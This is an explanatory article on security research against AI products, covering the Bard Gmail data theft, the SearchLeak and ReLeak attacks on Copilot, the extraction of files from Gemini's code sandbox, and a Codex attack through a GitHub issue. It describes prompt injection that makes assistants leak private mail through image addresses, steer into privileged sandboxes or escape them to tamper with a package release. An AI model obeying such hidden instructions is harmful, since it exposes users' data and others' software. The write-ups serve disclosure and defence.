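The contest was about language models, but two of the four flaws, the repeated signatures and the exposed key, did not involve them and could have turned up on any large website. Thacker's image flaw, a missing ownership check, was also ordinary, but the model made it more useful by turning a stored file into a readable description.

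Only the Gmail theft depended on a language model following instructions. It depended equally on Gardner knowing how to get around a browser rule, which web hackers had practised for years. This helps explain how people with little background in AI research could do so well. The Gmail finding paid far more than either of the Google Cloud flaws, presumably because it exposed private email in a product that Google had just launched.

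### Fixes, and the same theft in 2026

Rehberger's group reported its version on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had fixed the problem. Embrace The Red notes that the browser rule hadn't changed and that Bard still displayed images, so Google had probably begun filtering what Bard could put into an address. In *Hacking Google Bard*, a comment from that November, Willison wondered how well the filtering would hold up against variations. Carta's post doesn't mention fixes for any of the four flaws. Google has very likely fixed them all, but there is no public confirmation that it fixed the image flaw or the two in Google Cloud.

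Google later took a firmer approach. Google (2025) announced that Gemini, Bard's successor, would not display images from external addresses at all. It had also trained Gemini on examples of such attacks and added filters for malicious instructions, and Gemini now asks the user to confirm some risky actions. Refusing external images is the most dependable of these measures against this particular theft, because it works even when an attacker has fooled the model. (The security company Checkmarx reports, in an undated article, that Gemini did leak data through image requests. That contradicts Google's statement, unless the test came before the change or found an exception to it.)

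Blocking images still leaves other ways to send data out, however. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions for this kind of theft: the assistant can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. The security company Tenable found Gemini's images and links well guarded and looked for another route. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how hidden instructions could make Gemini visit a web address that contained the user's saved details and location. Google has since blocked that as well.

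AI assistants still had this problem in 2026. In June the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that clicking a genuine Microsoft link would set off a search of the victim's mailbox. Copilot then put the result into an image address. Microsoft's browser rule blocked unknown domains but trusted Bing, which can fetch any image whose address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing passed the stolen text on to the attacker. Google's rule had failed in much the same way in the attack on Bard three years earlier. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and found no sign that criminals had used it.

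OpenAI and Anthropic have had trouble too. OpenAI published new defences against data theft through web addresses nearly three years after Rehberger's report. Willison also highlights a 2026 attack on Claude, in which Ayush Paul found a hole in a web-fetching tool designed to prevent such leaks.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), writing for the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak*. Each began with an email the victim never had to open, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot read the email and followed the instructions hidden in it. One of the attacks again sent data out through an image that Bing fetched, and Microsoft did not patch it until 15 November, five months after SearchLeak became public. The other two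 did not depend on Copilot displaying images. One hid the data in a link inside a file that Copilot created, and Microsoft's own systems then followed the link. The other ran code that broke out of a sandbox's network restrictions. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no customers who lost data.

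## The 2024 test of Gemini's code sandbox

### The target

Carta and Gardner returned to Las Vegas in August 2024 for another bugSWAT. Google let them try a preview of the next Gemini update and gave them documents explaining its new features, including one that ran code. When they asked Gemini for a "hello world" program in Python, it wrote one and showed a button that ran it on Google's computers. Users could also replace Gemini's code with their own.

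Running strangers' programs is risky, so Google kept them in a sandbox built on gVisor. An ordinary program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or send data. gVisor is a substitute kernel that handles these tasks, so a malicious program has few chances to attack the real one. Carta writes on the Lupin & Holmes blog that he knew of nobody who had escaped this sandbox, and that an escape could earn $100,000.

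He and Gardner searched inside the sandbox for data that Google hadn't meant to leave there, rather than trying to escape it. The idea came from a member of Google's security team, and it was much more realistic for a short contest.

### Copying out the program

The sandbox ran only a version of Python that Google had compiled itself, so the pair had no shell, the command line an intruder would normally want for exploring a system. But that Python included a standard library for working with files, so they wrote a script with it that went through the folders and printed each file's name, size and permissions. The script found a 579 MB program called entry_point.

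The sandbox blocked every network connection they tried, so they could get data out only by printing it on the screen. The program file wasn't readable text, so they used base64, which encodes any file as letters, digits and a few symbols but makes it about a third longer. When they tried to print the whole encoded file, the sandbox hung until it timed out.

They then printed it in pieces of about 10 MB, which works out to roughly 58. Gardner automated this with Caido, a tool that captures a browser's requests and can resend them in bulk with small changes. They decoded and joined the pieces on their own computer. Carta writes that at three in the morning he was asleep on his keyboard while Gardner was still copying. Dates in the published file listing suggest they had unpacked the program by the morning of 7 August.

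### The approved source code

The program contained many references to google3, Google's internal code repository. Binwalk, a tool that finds files packed inside other files, extracted whole folders of Python source code. One folder held 22 files for Gemini's sandbox. Their names suggest that they ran Python, formatted error messages, prepared charts and passed requests to other Google services. One file contained a marker to detect attempts to print the script, so the pair had reason to think they had found something secret.

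They hadn't. Google's security team had approved this code for exposure well before launch and had simply left the marker in.

### A sandbox with more access

The code showed Carta and Gardner how Gemini used the sandbox to get information from services such as Google Flights, which had puzzled them because the sandbox had no network connection. Code in the sandbox wrote a structured message to a numbered channel, a Google system outside the sandbox carried out the request, and the answer came back on another channel. Carta and Gardner used message formats they found in the program to write their own requests and call some of these tools directly.

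The available services depended on whether Gemini or the user had started the sandbox. Google's staff had shown the pair a paper on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. Carta gives the example of a user who asks for the earliest flight from Toronto to New York. Gemini plans the search, writes Python code for it, starts a sandbox with access to Google Flights, runs the code and answers from the result. When a user started a sandbox with the button, the same channels existed, but services such as Google Flights didn't respond.

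The pair wondered whether prompt injection could get them into the sandbox with more access. They would put instructions in a request to influence Gemini's plan, so that Gemini itself would start that sandbox and run their code there. They tested this with Google's security team, and it occasionally seemed to work, though Carta gives no success rate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

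He hoped this would lead to a P0, a flaw of the highest priority. One message handler in the code looked as if it might read files on Google's internal systems. The attack was too unreliable for the pair to test properly, so Google's team investigated and found that code in the sandbox couldn't call that handler.

Apart from the internal files, the result was fairly modest. Google already treated all code in the sandbox as untrusted and filtered its requests from outside the sandbox. Carta argues that an attacker would still benefit, because code triggers actions more reliably than written instructions do and can combine several tools or falsify a tool's output. That's plausible, but he and Gardner didn't demonstrate it. They also tested only their own Gemini session, so they didn't show that an attacker could do any of this to another user.

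### The confirmed leak

They found the real leak the next day, while going through the program with Google's security team in a hotel suite as Gardner slept. They searched for "dogfood", Google's term for testing unreleased products on its own staff, and found parts of the company's internal proto files.

A proto file defines the structure of the messages that Google's systems exchange, but doesn't contain anyone's actual details. One of the exposed files, classification.proto, described the categories Google uses for user data. Carta also lists 16 files related to security, with titles that refer to credentials, permissions and identities. He withholds the search results for legal reasons.

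Google had reviewed the sandbox's contents, but an automated step in its build system added security definitions to any program that seemed to need them. The step added these confidential files to a program that didn't need them and that users could read. Carta doesn't state the reward for this finding or how Google fixed it.

He reports taking no user data and doesn't mention model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A 579 MB file is far too small to hold the weights of a leading model.

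The definitions could still help an attacker. brutecat's *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*, a researcher's 2026 account, describes using a proto file from a different leak to learn how Google's servers decide which websites may send them requests. The file didn't provide access by itself, but it meant the researcher didn't have to guess how the system worked. Carta and Gardner's leak was useful in the same way, so it was a real flaw, though much less serious than a break-in.

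### The dispute over the headline

Carta published the work in March 2025 under the title "We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code ...". A Google engineer who worked on the sandbox shared the post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and offered to answer questions. When somebody asked whether the title was accurate, the engineer called it "a bit sensationalized" but said the choice was up to the author. A moderator then changed the title on the site to mention the sandbox.

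The engineer was giving a personal opinion and had some interest in playing the finding down. But the engineer also shared the post, confirmed that the sandbox used gVisor and didn't dispute Carta's technical account.

Other readers were harsher, and some argued that the sandbox had worked as intended and that extracting text from a file hardly counted as hacking. Two pointed to a collection of Google's proto files that had been on GitHub for years. Another reader replied that those files had also become public through a vulnerability. If the collection included the same definitions, Carta and Gardner had revealed less than they thought, but Google had still exposed files it meant to keep private.

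In Carta's defence, it's clear from the title that he obtained only part of the source code, and Google gave him and Gardner its Most Valuable Hacker award, which he attributes to this finding. The topics listed for the pair's 2024 episode of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast include sandboxes, which fits his account, but Google doesn't seem to have published its reasons.

The title is misleading, even with its qualifier. Google had approved the exposure of the Gemini source code that the pair extracted, but had exposed a set of data definitions by mistake. The code came from a supporting tool, while most readers would take "Gemini" to mean the model. "Leaked" also suggests that Carta released the secret material, but he reported it to Google and kept its contents private. "Gemini's sandbox exposed confidential Google files" would have been an accurate and still impressive title.

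### Tokyo and later AI work

Carta was on a winning team again in April 2025, at a Google event in Tokyo. Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *We Won Google's AI Hacking Event in Tokyo* (2025) announces another Most Valuable Hacker title for its hosts, Gardner and Thacker. Carta and Ciarán "Monke" Cotter joined them to discuss the win. Zak Bennett of Google was also a guest, so the claim doesn't rest only on the winners' word. The episode notes don't describe the winning flaws, and Carta's company doesn't appear to have published them.

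Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* calls Tokyo its first dedicated AI bugSWAT, although Carta also describes the earlier Las Vegas contests as events about language models. Participants in Tokyo filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, an average of about $5,700 per report and more than double the average at the 2023 contest. This was still far less than at Google's cloud event that June, which paid about $12,300 per report. Google hasn't published how much of the Tokyo money went to Carta's team.

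Others at his company, Depi, have continued this kind of research. Worty and Madder (2026) describe an attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. Carta isn't listed as an author.

OpenAI used Codex to suggest labels for issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Since the public can post issues, an attacker could put instructions for Codex in one. Worty and Madder did this to run code in the agent's sandbox. They then escaped from the sandbox and tampered with a shared cache, much as Carta and Khan had proposed for Rollup. They write that the attack gave them control over the publishing process for Codex's official npm package, which has millions of downloads a month. An attacker could have used that control to send developers malicious code as a routine update.

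Depi had flagged the injection first, and customers had contacted the company, thinking it was a false alarm. OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish their work. This finding is potentially much more serious than the Gemini leak because it could have changed software on other people's computers.

### Carta's views on AI security

Carta's main complaint is that companies are adopting AI so quickly that it can feel as if "we forgot the fundamental security principles". The 2023 contest supports this complaint, since Bard failed to check who owned an image and Google had left a signing key in its source code. The Gemini sandbox is a weaker example because Google had followed basic security principles there. It had isolated the sandbox from the network, treated the code inside as untrusted and filtered requests from outside, and these measures worked.

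He also argues that companies should test AI systems thoroughly before launch, because a small oversight can become a larger problem once many features are connected. In the proto leak, for example, Google's team had reviewed the sandbox, but a build step written for another purpose added files the team hadn't meant to include, and noticing them required examining the finished program.

Carta overstates the case when he calls testing "the only way" to make sure everything stays secure. The limits Google designed into the sandbox restricted what he and Gardner could do before they found anything. Testing also can't cover every combination of features, especially when a model may respond differently to the same request.

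He is optimistic about AI agents that write out their reasoning. In the Gemini post, he says this makes them more transparent and helps developers understand and improve them. He seems to assume that the written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer, an assumption researchers dispute.

Carta's published concerns are about attackers exploiting AI products and the software around them. He doesn't appear to have published a view on wider AI risks, such as people losing control of very capable systems. He may have mentioned such risks in his podcast appearances about Google's events, though the listed topics are technical.

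### AI bug hunting since 2025

Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for such flaws. Rewards from the 2023 contest and the Tokyo event alone add up to at least $487,000, so Google may have left some event rewards out of its figure. heise online's *Google* reports that the company paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, about 5% of everything it paid to bug hunters that year.

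The highest basic reward in the new programme is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google pays for harmful results such as stolen data, stolen models or unauthorised actions, but not for a prompt injection, a jailbreak (a way round a model's restrictions) or an alignment problem on its own. Users can report those through the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn say these reports give Google's safety teams the details they need to retrain a model.

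Under these rules, the theft of Gmail messages through Bard would probably still qualify, because private data left the account. Getting Gemini to open a different sandbox probably wouldn't, unless the hunters could show what harm it allowed. The proto leak might belong in another programme, because Google counts a flaw as AI-related only if interacting with the model is an essential part of it, and Carta and Gardner had copied the file out with ordinary Python.

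Bug hunters now also use AI to do much of the searching. brutecat began such a project after attending a Google event in October 2025. (This was the event with 107 reports. Google says it took place in Mexico City, not New Mexico, and now puts the total rewards at $566,000.) brutecat collected access keys from Google's apps and websites, then gave an AI system tools for testing more than 1,500 of Google's APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

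The system tended to stop after a few attempts, so brutecat kept it from finishing until it had tried every function, and later divided the functions into smaller groups. The system looked mainly for missing access checks. brutecat investigated its leads by hand to see whether they could become more serious, and one led to remote code execution. The project earned $500,000, ten times the total that Carta reported for his team in 2023. Much of the skill went into collecting the keys and building the tools.

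Gardner has also changed how he works. In YesWeHack's *How LLMs are changing Bug Bounty* (2026), he describes running four sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while he hacks manually. A separate automated system attacks targets he has chosen, and another agent checks its findings for false alarms. He says that he now submits more reports and hasn't seen much change in their quality. Claude Code also helped him exploit a flaw on a very well-known website by working through a complex protobuf format. The Gemini leak exposed formats from the same family.

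Less careful use of AI has created problems for the companies that receive the reports. By spring 2026 some organisations were struggling with the volume, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used software, had stopped accepting new reports, according to SecurityWeek. In July the security newsletter tl;dr sec passed on advice for hunters facing this competition, which was to look for types of flaws that others had missed and to follow people who had turned their automated tools into companies, such as Carta.

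Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 because it was receiving a growing number of automated reports, most of them invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, writes that the company expects to announce its plans for the programme in early 2027. The AI programme is separate, and Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, which is Depi's speciality.
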